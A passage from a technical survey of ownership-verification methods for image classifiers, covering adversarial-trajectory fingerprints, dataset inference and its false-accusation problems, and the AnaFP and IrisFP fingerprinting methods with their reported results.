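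Adversarial training was the only modification to a surrogate that had much effect on the encoder's score. On Fashion-MNIST, similarity stayed above 0.88 after fine-tuning, pruning or storing the weights at lower precision. After 270 rounds of adversarial training, the surrogates were no longer distinguishable from independent models, but they had lost 17 percentage points of accuracy.

### A chain of points instead of one

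In 2024, Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *United We Stand, Divided We Fall*, proposed a method called ADV-TRA that requires no encoder. It replaces each fingerprint point with an adversarial trajectory, a chain of inputs that starts from an ordinary image and crosses one boundary after another. To move from one input to the next, the owner takes a step towards a target class, as in IGSM, but with an adjustable size s_i:

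x_(i+1) = x_i − s_i · sign(∇L(x_i, target))

Here L measures how far the source is from predicting the target. With fixed steps, a chain might cross the boundary almost immediately or never reach it. Xu and colleagues therefore adjust the step lengths until only the last of l inputs gets the target's label. They also make each step shorter than the one before, so that the inputs lie closer together near the boundary. The chain then continues beyond the boundary with the same steps in reverse order. The owner starts again from the chain's last input, towards another class.

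In a made-up example, a chain has l = 3 and steps of 4, 2 and 1. Positions are distances from the original cat picture. The source's boundary is at 6.5, a modified copy's is at 7.5 and an independent model's is at 15.

| Position | Source | Modified copy | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | cat | cat | cat |
| 6 | cat | cat | cat |
| 7 | dog | cat | cat |
| 8 | dog | dog | cat |
| 10 | dog | dog | cat |
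| 14 | dog | dog | cat |
| Share of labels that differ from the source's | 0% | 17% | 67% |

Xu and colleagues call this share the mutation rate and count a trajectory as a match if the rate is below 50%. The copy matches even though its boundary has moved past the input at 7, where a single-point fingerprint would have failed. A single point at 10 would also have worked for both models, but the owner can't know in advance which distance will work, and a chain covers several distances.

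A chain across one boundary can still match an independent model. If the independent model's boundary were at 9, only two of its six labels would differ and it would count as stolen. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, trajectories between only two classes did worse than universal perturbations. Detection improved sharply as the number of classes rose to six, so most of the benefit seems to come from combining several boundaries. Even a trajectory through ten classes follows a single path from a single image, so it provides local evidence from several places but doesn't measure a property of the boundary as a whole.

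### Results on modified copies

Xu and colleagues tested 50 modified copies and 50 independent models on CIFAR-10. The table shows the average share of fingerprints that matched, with each trajectory counting as one fingerprint.

| Suspect model | IPGuard | Conferrable examples | Universal perturbation | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with all layers fine-tuned | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
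| Copy with last layer reset, then all layers retrained | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Copy with 80% of weights pruned | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Copy after adversarial training (worst case) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Independent, same architecture and data | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Independent, different architecture and data | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

All four methods recognise the fine-tuned copies about equally well. Trajectories do better mainly because they match far fewer independent models and hold up better after adversarial training. Their AUC was 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on ImageNet.

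The single-point results look suspiciously poor. Independently trained networks with the source's architecture and training data matched the source on 63% of IPGuard's points here, compared with at most 9% in the original experiment, which also used a ResNet20 and CIFAR-10. Better settings for IPGuard would probably have narrowed the gap considerably.

Xu and colleagues also report that trajectories detected every CIFAR-10 copy at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 50 independent models, the lowest possible rate above zero is 2%, so the 1% figure means only that none of the 50 was flagged. The upper limit on the false-positive rate is still 5.8%.

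A threshold for the share of matching trajectories that works for one classifier may not work for another. On ImageNet, the share fell below 0.5 within 12 rounds of fine-tuning, and to 0.29 after 50 rounds for copies whose last layer had also been reset. Independent models stayed at or below about 0.14, so the copies could still be distinguished from them. But an owner who required half of the trajectories to match would have missed all of these copies.

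### Results on surrogates

For surrogates, Xu and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that are correct (precision) with the share of thefts caught (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Three extraction attacks produced the surrogates, which always had the same architecture as the source. PRADA queries the source with synthetic data, Knockoff uses images from other domains, and HL works without real images and receives only labels.

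| Attack and task | IPGuard | Conferrable examples | Universal perturbation | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, CIFAR-100 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Knockoff, CIFAR-100 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| HL, CIFAR-100 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| PRADA, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Knockoff, ImageNet | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| HL, ImageNet | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

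If half of the cases are thefts, accusing every model gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. Assuming such a balance, trajectories did no better than this baseline against HL. They clearly beat it against the other two attacks, which suggests that surrogates of the same architecture inherit some of the source's labels along these paths.

Yang and colleagues had much less success detecting distilled models, including some with other architectures. The AUC for trajectories was 0.660 on CIFAR-10 and 0.561 on CIFAR-100. At one threshold for CIFAR-10, they caught 75% of the distilled models but also flagged 27% of the independent ones.

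Adversarial training produced the most contradictory results. Yang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.742 for trajectories on adversarially trained copies of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, while Geng and colleagues measured 0.025 for the same architecture and image collection. An AUC of 0.025 means that when a stolen copy is paired with an independent model, the independent model matches the source more often in 39 of 40 pairs. This could happen if the training made the copies keep the original image's label along most of the chain, while independent models sometimes followed the source into the next class. The settings matter a great deal, and a long chain evidently doesn't guarantee that stolen copies will remain detectable when the boundary moves away from the images everywhere.

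### Queries and access

Both methods need far more queries than a fingerprint of 100 separate points. The table uses the settings from the original experiments and the times Yang and colleagues reported for a ResNet-18.

| | IPGuard | Universal perturbation | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers needed from the suspect | labels | preferably probabilities | labels |
| Queries | 100 | 4,000 (20 fingerprints of 100 images, with and without the perturbation) | 4,000 (100 trajectories of 40 inputs, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) |
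| Stand-in models to train | none | 10 | none |
| Time to make the fingerprint | about 1 minute | 4 hours 55 minutes | 58 minutes |

Peng and colleagues found that their method still separated surrogates from independent models when the suspect returned only its top class with a confidence value, though the gap was smaller. With the top three classes, it worked about as well as with all of them. Xu and colleagues point out another weakness of universal perturbations. Every altered query contains the same change, so a thief who discovered that change could make the whole fingerprint useless.

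Part of the advantage of trajectories might come from using 40 times as many queries. Geng and colleagues allowed each method 200 queries, enough for five trajectories of 40 inputs. With a ResNet-18 source on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.799 for trajectories, 0.732 for universal perturbations and 0.675 for IPGuard. With a MobileNet-V2 source, trajectories and IPGuard were nearly tied, at 0.824 and 0.821, and on CIFAR-100 IPGuard was slightly ahead.

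Neither method works directly if the suspect model produces a different kind of output. *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a thief who keeps most of a stolen classifier but replaces its final part, so that it outlines objects in a picture instead of classifying the picture. The modified network no longer returns the labels or class probabilities that both methods compare.

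## Dataset inference: distance to the boundary as a trace of training data

In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) look for a trace of the owner's training data in the suspect model. The fingerprints described so far test whether the suspect agrees with the source model at chosen points or in its response to a chosen perturbation.

Training adjusts a network until it classifies its training examples correctly and confidently, which tends to push the boundary away from them. New examples of the same kind don't affect training, so on average they lie slightly closer to the boundary. A copy or a surrogate learns from the same training examples, directly or through the source. If it keeps some of this difference, its input-space margins will be larger on the owner's private training examples than on public examples that the source never saw. The test therefore compares the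 suspect's margins on these two sets of examples, rather than comparing its answers with the source's.

### From distances to a p-value

With full access to the suspect model, the owner can use MinGD. For each class, this method uses gradient descent to search for the smallest change to the image that makes the model predict that class. The owner measures the change by the sum of all the pixel changes, their straight-line length, and the largest change to any pixel. With ten classes, these three measures give 30 numbers per image. For CIFAR-100, Maini and colleagues used only the ten classes to which the model gave the highest probabilities.

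If the suspect model returns only labels, the owner can use Blind Walk. This method picks a random direction, moves the image along it in equal steps until the label changes, and records the distance. It repeats this 30 times per image, using three kinds of random noise, and abandons any walk after 50 steps. Testing 100 images took fewer than 30,000 queries, or about ten per walk, whereas IPGuard needs one query per image.

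Blind Walk usually worked better than MinGD, although it uses less information. Maini and colleagues suggest this is because even training images have adversarial examples close by. MinGD finds these small pockets of the wrong class, while a random walk usually misses them and gives a more typical distance to the boundary.

The owner then trains a small network, the scorer, to distinguish private from public examples by their 30 distances in the source model. It learns to give private examples lower scores. To test a suspect, the owner measures the distances again in that model and puts them through the same scorer. The effect size is

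Δμ = average score of public examples − average score of private examples

A t-test compares the suspect's average scores on the two kinds of example. It gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true averages were equal. If the p-value is below a limit such as 1%, the owner declares the suspect stolen. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

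A p-value of 1% means that an innocent model would produce evidence at least this strong 1% of the time. *Is this model mine?*, a blog post by Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) about the method, wrongly describes it as a 1% chance that the suspect is innocent. If one suspect in 100 is stolen, and the test catches every theft but also flags 1% of innocent models, about half of the owner's accusations will be wrong.

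### Why many weak signals add up

Membership inference tries to determine whether a model was trained on one specific example. It often does little better than chance, because images naturally vary in their distance from the decision boundary. Maini and colleagues use a linear classifier to show why a set of examples can reveal more than a single example.

Each input in their model has a useful part and a noisy part. The useful part is a fixed pattern u multiplied by the label y, which is +1 or −1. The noisy part, n, consists of D random numbers with variance σ², unrelated to the label. The classifier starts with all weights at zero, sees each of m training examples once, and adds y times the input to its weights. The weights on the noisy part end up as

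w = y₁n₁ + y₂n₂ + … + y_m n_m

The margin of an example, which in a linear model is proportional to its distance from the boundary, is

c + y(w·n)

where c is the same for every example. For a new example, n is unrelated to w, so the second term averages zero. For a training example, w already contains yn. Multiplying yn by yn gives the squared length of n, which is never negative and averages Dσ². Training examples therefore have margins that are larger by Dσ² on average.

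With 50,000 training examples, 900 noisy numbers and σ = 1, this advantage is 900. But the noise from the other training examples gives the margins a standard deviation of √(mD)σ², or about 6,700. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify a single example correctly only about 53% of the time.

Averaging reduces the noise without reducing the advantage. If the owner compares k private examples with k public ones and puts the threshold at half the expected difference, the probability of a wrong verdict is

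1 − Φ(½√(kD / 2m))

where Φ(s) is the share of a bell curve that lies below s standard deviations. The table gives this probability for m = 50,000.

| Private examples compared (k) | Wrong verdicts, 900 noisy numbers | Wrong verdicts, 10 noisy numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 49% |
| 100 | 32% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 44% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in a million | 31% |
| 50,000 | about 1 in 10²⁶ | 13% |

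Maini and colleagues give a figure of 1 in 10²⁶ for their method, but that figure requires all 50,000 private examples. With only ten, the linear model predicts that verdicts would be almost random. The model explains why averaging helps, but their experiments must succeed with ten examples because the difference is much stronger in real networks.

In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that the second column of error rates is more realistic. If the useful pattern is weak, a lot of noise makes the classifier inaccurate. Under their assumptions, its accuracy cannot exceed 62% with 1,000 noisy numbers, but can reach 99.9% with ten. With an accurate model, the owner would therefore still have a 31% chance of making a false accusation, even after using 10,000 private examples.

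This depends on the pattern being weak, since a classifier could be accurate despite more noise if the pattern were stronger. The 31% also assumes a fixed threshold. A t-test accounts for the noise, so in this linear model, using too few examples would mostly give inconclusive results, and the owner would miss thefts more often than make false accusations.

### Results on stolen models

Maini and colleagues trained wide ResNets as source models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested suspect models made in several ways. The table shows the Blind Walk results with ten private examples. The p-values of stolen models are orders of magnitude smaller than those of independently trained models.

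| Suspect | Effect, CIFAR-10 | p-value | Effect, CIFAR-100 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source model itself | 1.82 | 10⁻⁴² | 1.97 | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 1.84 | 10⁻²⁷ | 1.42 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Different architecture, trained on the private data | 1.40 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.47 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Distilled from the source on the private data | 0.78 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Surrogate trained on probabilities | 1.05 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.18 | 10⁻¹ |
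| Surrogate trained on labels | 1.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.11 | 10⁻¹ |
| Model distilled with artificial images | 0.41 | 10⁻² | 0.41 | 10⁻² |
| Independent control | −0.40 | 0.68 | −1.79 | 1 |

The two CIFAR-100 surrogates were the hardest to detect with ten examples. The thief's queries were 500,000 images chosen for their resemblance to CIFAR-10, which may be one reason these surrogates carried less of the trace. MinGD lowered their p-values to about 10⁻². In most scenarios, fewer than 50 private examples were enough to reach the 1% level, and often only 20 were needed.

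The trace can survive even when the thief's queries look nothing like the private data. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, Maini and colleagues trained a surrogate on the source model's outputs for random noise. The surrogate classified 90.2% of test images correctly, and dataset inference still gave an effect size of 0.475, with a p-value of about 0.01.

These p-values, like the 99.99% confidence reported for universal perturbations, don't measure the rate of false accusations. The main comparisons included one independent control for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Even if these three were a random sample of innocent models and the test cleared them all, the 95% upper limit on that rate would be 63%.

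### A match points to data

The third row of the table shows most clearly what the test identifies. Someone who steals the data and trains a different architecture from scratch uses none of the source model's weights or answers. By the definition used for fingerprints, the resulting model is independent, and flagging it would be a false positive. Yet the effect was larger for this model than for any surrogate.

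The ImageNet experiment shows the same thing with public models. Maini and colleagues used a Wide ResNet as the source and tested AlexNet and Inception V3, two other networks pre-trained on ImageNet. The effects were 0.79 and 1.09, with p-values of about one in a thousand or lower. They count this as a success because they were simulating theft of the training data. But an owner who used the result to claim that AlexNet was a copy of the Wide ResNet would have been wrong.

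IPGuard flagged none of the 50 independently trained networks that shared the source model's architecture and CIFAR-10 training images. Dataset inference would probably flag all of them. An owner who trained on a public dataset can't use dataset inference to show that anyone copied the model, because any competitor's model trained on that dataset should match too.

Two models can match even when their training data only partly overlaps. In another SVHN experiment, a competitor added a share of the owner's images to its own training set. The effect was −0.17 with none of the owner's images, 0.50 with 30% of them, and 0.57 with all of them. Models from two companies that bought overlapping data from the same supplier could therefore match even if neither company had copied the other's model.

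Dataset inference suits some owners well. A hospital whose patient scans have leaked, for example, may care more about who trained on them than about whose network was copied. But the hospital needs separate evidence that nobody else had lawful access to the scans, and it can't tell from a match whether the suspect's makers used the scans directly or used a model trained on them.

### Flagging models trained on separate data

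A more serious problem is that the test can flag a model whose makers had none of the owner's examples. In *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* (2021), Li, Zhu and colleagues randomly split the CIFAR-10 training set into two halves and trained a ResNet on one and a VGG on the other. Dataset inference flagged each model as stolen from the other, with p-values of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method based on a watermark, but Szyller and colleagues, who were not promoting one, found the same problem.

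Szyller and colleagues also noticed a flaw in the original control model, which had trained on the same public images that the owner compared with the private ones. The public images should therefore lie further from the control's boundary, which pushes the effect below zero and makes the control easy to clear of theft. A real competitor would usually have trained on neither set.

The owner received one random half of the training set, the competitor received the other half, and the official test set served as the public examples. The table gives averages over five runs with ten private examples.

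| Model | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Effect | p-value | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 87% | 1.62 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 65% | 1.80 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Competitor with separate data | 87% | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ | 66% | 0.32 | 10⁻² |
| Original type of control | 64% | −0.29 | 0.46 | 51% | −0.37 | 0.67 |

On CIFAR-10, the competitor's effect was larger than either surrogate's in the original experiment, but the comparison is rough because the scorers differ. The CIFAR-100 result is much weaker and lies close to the 1% limit.

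Szyller and colleagues attribute the false accusations to the similarity of networks trained on the same kind of data. They prove that, under certain conditions, two deep networks with the same structure, trained on separate samples of such data, have average margins within a small distance ε of each other with probability at least one half. They conclude that the test will flag the competitor.

The theorem alone does not establish that conclusion. A network trained on neither the private nor the public examples should have the same average margin on both, if both sets are random samples of the same kind of data. If the source's margins are almost identical to that network's, the owner should have trouble detecting the source, too. The theorem gives a reason to expect the two networks to be confused, but the result could equally be missed thefts.

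An effect of 1.14 therefore needs another explanation. The private and public images may differ slightly, or the scorer may have learned something about particular images that carries over from one network to the next. Szyller and colleagues trained the scorer on more varied public examples, including some of the competitor's data, and then tried a larger scorer. The competitor's effect fell to 0.83 and 0.84, with p-values of 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁷, so the result was still clearly a false accusation. A direct check would be to set aside the public examples at random from the same collection as the private ones, and to keep the images that train the scorer out of the final test.

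When Szyller and colleagues raised the number of private examples to 100, the p-values fell for the competitor as well as for the source, so false accusations became more likely. More examples reduce random noise, but they also make a small systematic difference look more certain. Suppose an innocent model's scores for private and public examples differ by half a standard deviation. The typical p-value is about 0.14 with ten of each and about 0.0003 with 100 of each. The linear model predicts fewer false accusations with more examples because it assumes that no such difference exists.

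Using more examples also exposes more private data, because each query shows the suspect's operator a private example or a slightly altered version of one. An owner of medical or insurance records may not be allowed to reveal many.

### What the original authors did next

Szyller and colleagues thank the researchers who developed the original method for feedback. Later papers by some of those researchers don't rebut the reported false accusations, but they are stricter about the conditions the test needs.

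In *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022), Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, including Papernot, adapted the method to encoders, networks that turn images into lists of features and have no decision boundary. They merged and re-divided SVHN's official training and test images because the two sets follow different distributions, and dataset inference assumes they follow the same one. The original dataset inference experiments on SVHN used the official division, so part of their effects could reflect this difference, although the control without any of the owner's images passed. Dziedzic and colleagues also acknowledge that their test could wrongly flag an independent encoder. Their controls were trained on different image collections, which made them easier to clear than a competitor's encoder trained on similar data.

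*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a language model was trained on a given set of texts, rather than whether someone stole a model. The owner of the texts must supply others that nobody else has seen, such as unpublished drafts, from the same distribution for comparison. The test gave no false positives when it compared random halves of a set of texts that the model had not been trained on. But the random division made the halves alike, whereas an author's drafts may differ from the published work.

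Even random division can fail if the examples come in groups. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) randomly divided one author's blog posts and fine-tuned a language model on some of them. They compared two sets of posts that the model had not trained on. In all five versions of the experiment, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on one of these sets, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A classifier given only the text could barely tell the sets apart (AUC between 0.52 and 0.59).

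Zhao and colleagues took between 5 and 25 passages from each post, and passages from one post share a topic. Treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence, as does treating 100 answers from one network as independent. To correct for this, they generate artificial comparison texts and check whether a classifier separates real from artificial text better when it has the suspect's outputs as well as the text.

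Current tests for language models still have this difficulty. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that just over 60% of the verdicts were correct across the methods it examined, including the 2024 method and the version with artificial texts. These tests measure how well a model predicts text, not distances to a boundary, so we can infer little from the figure about the error rate for image classifiers. But both kinds of test depend on comparing examples that a model has seen with similar examples that it hasn't.

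### Losing the trace through adversarial training

Dataset inference can also miss a theft. Maini and colleagues listed adversarial training as an open question in 2021, and Szyller and colleagues later tested it on a thief who had taken the owner's entire training set. They expected this theft to be the hardest to hide, because the thief's model has the same architecture as the owner's and learns from the same examples. Each figure below is an average over five runs with ten private examples.

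| Training on the private data | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Effect | p-value | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (the source) | 92% | 1.59 | 10⁻²¹ | 73% | 1.58 | 10⁻³¹ |
| Adversarial (the thief) | 86% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 60% | 0.11 | 0.43 |

The test was inconclusive for both stolen models, though the thief lost 6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Conferrable examples have the same weakness, although they are used to detect a different trace. Longer random walks did not help. When Szyller and colleagues raised the limit from 50 steps to 200, the effect stayed between 0.10 and 0.14.

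Adversarial training may still leave evidence of the private data that MinGD or another measurement could detect, since Szyller and colleagues tested only Blind Walk. They point to earlier work in which some membership tests did better on adversarially trained networks that overfit their training data. They did not test adversarial training on a surrogate, though they argue that it would work there too. A thief with only an exact copy of the source's weights might not have enough data for adversarial training.

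Differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any single example, might also weaken the trace. Maini and colleagues did not test this, but they expect dataset inference to still work at practical privacy settings, because the test combines many examples and needs only a small influence from each.

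## AnaFP and IrisFP: how far from the boundary a fingerprint should lie

A fingerprint input can lie too close to the source's boundary or too far past it, as in the toy example with three lines. IPGuard uses one distance setting, k, for a whole fingerprint and finds a workable value by trial. Two methods released in March 2026 try to improve on this. AnaFP, by Yang and colleagues, calculates a range of distances for each input. IrisFP, by Geng and colleagues, looks for points near many boundaries at once and tests them in groups.

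### Two limits on the distance

To make an AnaFP fingerprint, the owner starts with a training image x that the source classifies correctly with a large logit margin. The Carlini–Wagner attack then finds the smallest change d that changes the label the source assigns, so that x + d lies on the boundary. The fingerprint input is x + t·d, where t is the stretch factor. At t = 1 the input is on the boundary, and almost any alteration to the model could change the input's label. A larger t moves the input further into the new class, where independent models are more likely to assign the same label as the source.

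The limits on t depend on the length of d, written ‖d‖, and on four other quantities. The values here are made up.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ‖d‖ | length of the smallest change that alters the source's label | 0.5 |
| c | how fast the source's logit margin changes with distance at the boundary | 4 |
| e | the most that any theft shifts one of the source's logits at the fingerprint input | 0.3 |
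| m | the smallest logit margin of any independent model at the starting image | 6 |
| L | the most that any independent model's logits change per unit of distance | 3 |

The lower limit protects against missed thefts. The fingerprint input lies (t − 1)‖d‖ beyond the boundary, so the new class's logit there exceeds the original class's by about c(t − 1)‖d‖. A theft can lower the new class's logit by e and raise the original's by e, so the gap must be greater than 2e for the input to keep its new class. An IPGuard point survives shifts of less than k/2 for the same reason.

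The upper limit protects innocent models. An independent model favours the original class by at least m at the starting image. Over the distance t‖d‖, each of its logits changes by at most Lt‖d‖, so its lead shrinks by at most 2Lt‖d‖. It keeps the original label as long as this is less than m. Solving both conditions for t gives

1 + 2e/(c‖d‖) < t < m/(2L‖d‖)

With the example values, t must lie between 1.3 and 2.0. If the thief changes the model more drastically and e is 1.2, the lower limit rises to 2.2. No value of t then satisfies both conditions, so the owner has to discard this starting image.

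The lower limit comes from a linear approximation, which assumes that the source's lead keeps growing beyond the boundary at c, the rate measured at the boundary. At t = 1.3 the predicted lead is 0.6, exactly 2e. If the lead grew only half as fast, it would be 0.3, and a theft within the permitted range could reverse it. The owner has the source, so they could avoid this problem by measuring its lead at the finished input.

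The proof also compares only the new class with the original one. Suppose the new class is "truck" and the original is "cat". A stolen model that still ranks truck above cat might rank dog above both, and its answer would no longer match the fingerprint. IPGuard's search includes a term that keeps third classes out of the top two places, but AnaFP's formula has no equivalent.

The upper limit is stricter than it needs to be. L restricts the combined length of all the logit changes, not each change separately. If that length is at most s, the gap between two logits can change by at most √2·s, but the proof allows for 2s. Using √2 instead of 2 would raise the upper limit in the example from 2.0 to 2.8, which leaves room for a fingerprint even when e is 1.2. AnaFP therefore probably discards some starting images that would have worked.

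### Why surrogates leave less room

Multiplying the limits by ‖d‖ turns them into distances from the starting image. Some value of t will work only if

‖d‖ + 2e/c < m/(2L)

The left side is the distance at which even the most altered stolen model should have switched to the new class. The right side is the distance within which every independent model should still give the original label. In the example, the left side is 0.65 and the right side is 1.0 when e = 0.3. The two sides are equal at e = 1.0, and the left side is 1.1 at e = 1.2.

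The starting image must therefore be close to the source model's boundary but have a large margin in independent models. These requirements tend to conflict because networks tend to classify the same images confidently. In tests by Yang and colleagues, images with a source margin below 2.5 produced no valid fingerprints. Those between 2.5 and 5 produced three for CIFAR-10, and those above 5 produced 57. A large margin in other networks evidently mattered more than a short distance in the source.

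If an independent model's logits at the fingerprint input were all within e of the source's, then by the argument for the lower limit it would give the source's new label and be wrongly identified as stolen. At a valid fingerprint input, every stolen model's logits must therefore be closer to the source's than any independent model's are. Lightly fine-tuned models should usually meet this requirement, because they start from the source's weights. A surrogate trained by extraction starts from random weights, as an independent model does, and its logits may be almost as far from the source's as an independent model's are.

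However, e can exaggerate how different a surrogate is. Adding 5 to every logit changes neither the labels nor the probabilities, so a surrogate could reproduce the source's probabilities exactly and still have an e of 5. The formula would then require t to be above 6 in the example, even though the two models' boundaries are identical. Measuring shifts in the gaps between logits would avoid this. An input that fails AnaFP's condition may still help to recognise surrogates, but this isn't guaranteed.

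### How the guarantee is lost

For the limits to guarantee that every stolen model matches and no independent model does, e, m and L would have to cover all such models, including those not yet trained. Yang and colleagues estimate these three values from two pools of stand-ins, much as Lukas and colleagues used stand-ins to find conferrable examples. One pool has six stolen models, made by fine-tuning and distillation, and the other has six independent models.

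The most cautious estimate uses the smallest margin in the pool, but if the six independent models were a random sample, up to 39% of all independent models could have a smaller one, by the same formula that limits the rate of false accusations. Yang and colleagues also estimate L between the starting image and the boundary, but the fingerprint input lies further out, where the logits may change faster.

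In practice, cautious estimates also left the owner with no usable fingerprints, so Yang and colleagues replaced the extremes with quantiles. The 0.5 quantile is the median, so half of the pool has a smaller value. The strictest setting in the table uses a very low quantile for m and a very high one for L.

| Quantile for m | Quantile for L | Valid fingerprint inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | none |
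| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 33 | 0.906 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 103 | 0.959 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

For CIFAR-10, they used the median for both. Half of the independent stand-ins then have a smaller margin than the formula assumes, and half have logits that change faster. If these are different halves, none of the six satisfies both assumptions. The AUC shows that the formula still ranks the candidates usefully, but it no longer guarantees anything, even for the models in the pool.

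Yang and colleagues kept e at the largest value in the pool, because relaxing it made almost no difference. The limit for independent models was the main reason inputs were ruled out, even though the stolen pool included distilled models.

Because e depends on the fingerprint input and therefore on t, the owner can't calculate the lower limit directly. AnaFP tries 500 values of t and picks the one furthest from both limits. In the example, it would pick t = 1.65 if e stayed at 0.3.

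Yang and colleagues also tried choosing the valid t nearest to either limit, which did only slightly worse. Giving all fingerprint inputs the same lead in probability, much as IPGuard gives them the same logit margin, did worse than that, and putting every input exactly at one of the limits did worse still. The version with equal leads and the two versions at the limits did not discard starting images that had no valid t, so discarding those images may have contributed more than finding the best distance for the others.

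### AnaFP's results

Yang and colleagues gave AnaFP the same tests as IPGuard, on models outside the pools. The source model was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a simpler kind of network for MNIST. Each figure is an AUC averaged over five runs.

| Stolen model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned copy | 1.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.979 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
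| Copy with added noise, then fine-tuned | 0.978 | 0.957 | 1.000 |
| Copy pruned, then fine-tuned | 0.989 | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| Copy after adversarial training | 0.983 | 0.930 | 0.987 |
| Distilled model | 0.756 | 0.596 | 0.792 |
| All six kinds above | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.963 |
| Distilled from a pruned copy | 0.689 | 0.574 | 0.788 |

On a fourth task, classifying proteins represented as graphs, AnaFP's overall AUC was 0.926. On each task, AnaFP had the highest overall AUC of the methods tested. The next best methods were adversarial trajectories on CIFAR-10 (0.878) and CIFAR-100 (0.850), and universal perturbations on MNIST (0.906).

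On adversarially trained copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers, AnaFP scored 0.983, far above IPGuard's 0.616, although AnaFP's pool contained no such copies. But these copies started from the source's weights. Conferrable examples failed on a surrogate adversarially trained from scratch, and Yang and colleagues did not test that case.

Distillation remains a serious weakness for AnaFP. At one threshold on CIFAR-10, it recognised 80% of the distilled models but also flagged 22% of the independent ones. If 10 of 100 suspect models were distilled from the source and the other 90 were independent, the owner would make about eight correct accusations and 20 false ones.

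AUC fell from 0.979 for fine-tuned copies to 0.756 for distilled models. Both figures used the same independent models, so the fall must come from the stolen ones. If the lower limit had held for the new distilled models, they would have matched on every input and scored at least as well as the copies. The distilled models in the pool evidently represented the new ones poorly, even though both were made in much the same way.

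The overall scores partly hide this because only one sixth of the stolen models were distilled. On CIFAR-100, the other five kinds have an average AUC of 0.952. If half the stolen models were distilled, the overall AUC would be 0.774 instead of 0.893. Owners who sell access to a model through a service and never release its weights should rely more on the distillation row than on the overall score.

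The AUC hardly changed once the pools had more than six models, so larger pools would not obviously help. A less varied pool, with only fine-tuned copies and independent models of the source's architecture, still gave an AUC of 0.912. Making the fingerprint for a ResNet-18 took 33 minutes, which includes choosing the images, running the attack and searching for t, but not training the stand-ins. An owner may be able to avoid some of this training by using public models for the independent pool.

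### IrisFP: groups of inputs near many boundaries

AnaFP looks for the right distance from a single boundary. IrisFP instead changes an image until the source is almost undecided among all classes, with one class slightly ahead. For K classes, the search aims for these probabilities:

- chosen class: 1/K + τ
- each other class: (1 − 1/K − τ)/(K − 1)

Geng and colleagues set τ to 0.2 for CIFAR-10, so the target probability is 30% for the chosen class and about 7.8% for each of the other nine. The search reduces the difference between these targets and the source's actual probabilities, and penalizes large changes to the image.

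The chosen class's logit exceeds every other class's by ln(0.30/0.078), or about 1.35, so a theft that shifts each logit by less than 0.67 can't change the label. This argument also covers third classes, which AnaFP's lower limit does not. The parameter τ has much the same role as t and k. Detection was slightly worse when τ was very small, because the label was too easy to change, and when τ was very large, because too many independent models gave the same label.

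Geng and colleagues argue that points near where many boundaries meet can have a larger lead without being deep inside a class. They support this with a drawing of two points but give no derivation. The more convincing benefit may be that an independent model has more ways to disagree with the source. Near a boundary between two classes, an independent model has only two likely answers and may match the source's by luck, which should happen less often where ten classes almost tie.

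The owner then makes small changes to each such image to produce a group of five similar inputs, pushing the source's prediction on each input towards a randomly chosen class. Suppose the source labels one group truck, bird, ship, frog and deer. An independent model with no boundaries in that region gives all five inputs the same label, so it can match the source on at most one. A fine-tuned copy may still match the source on four.

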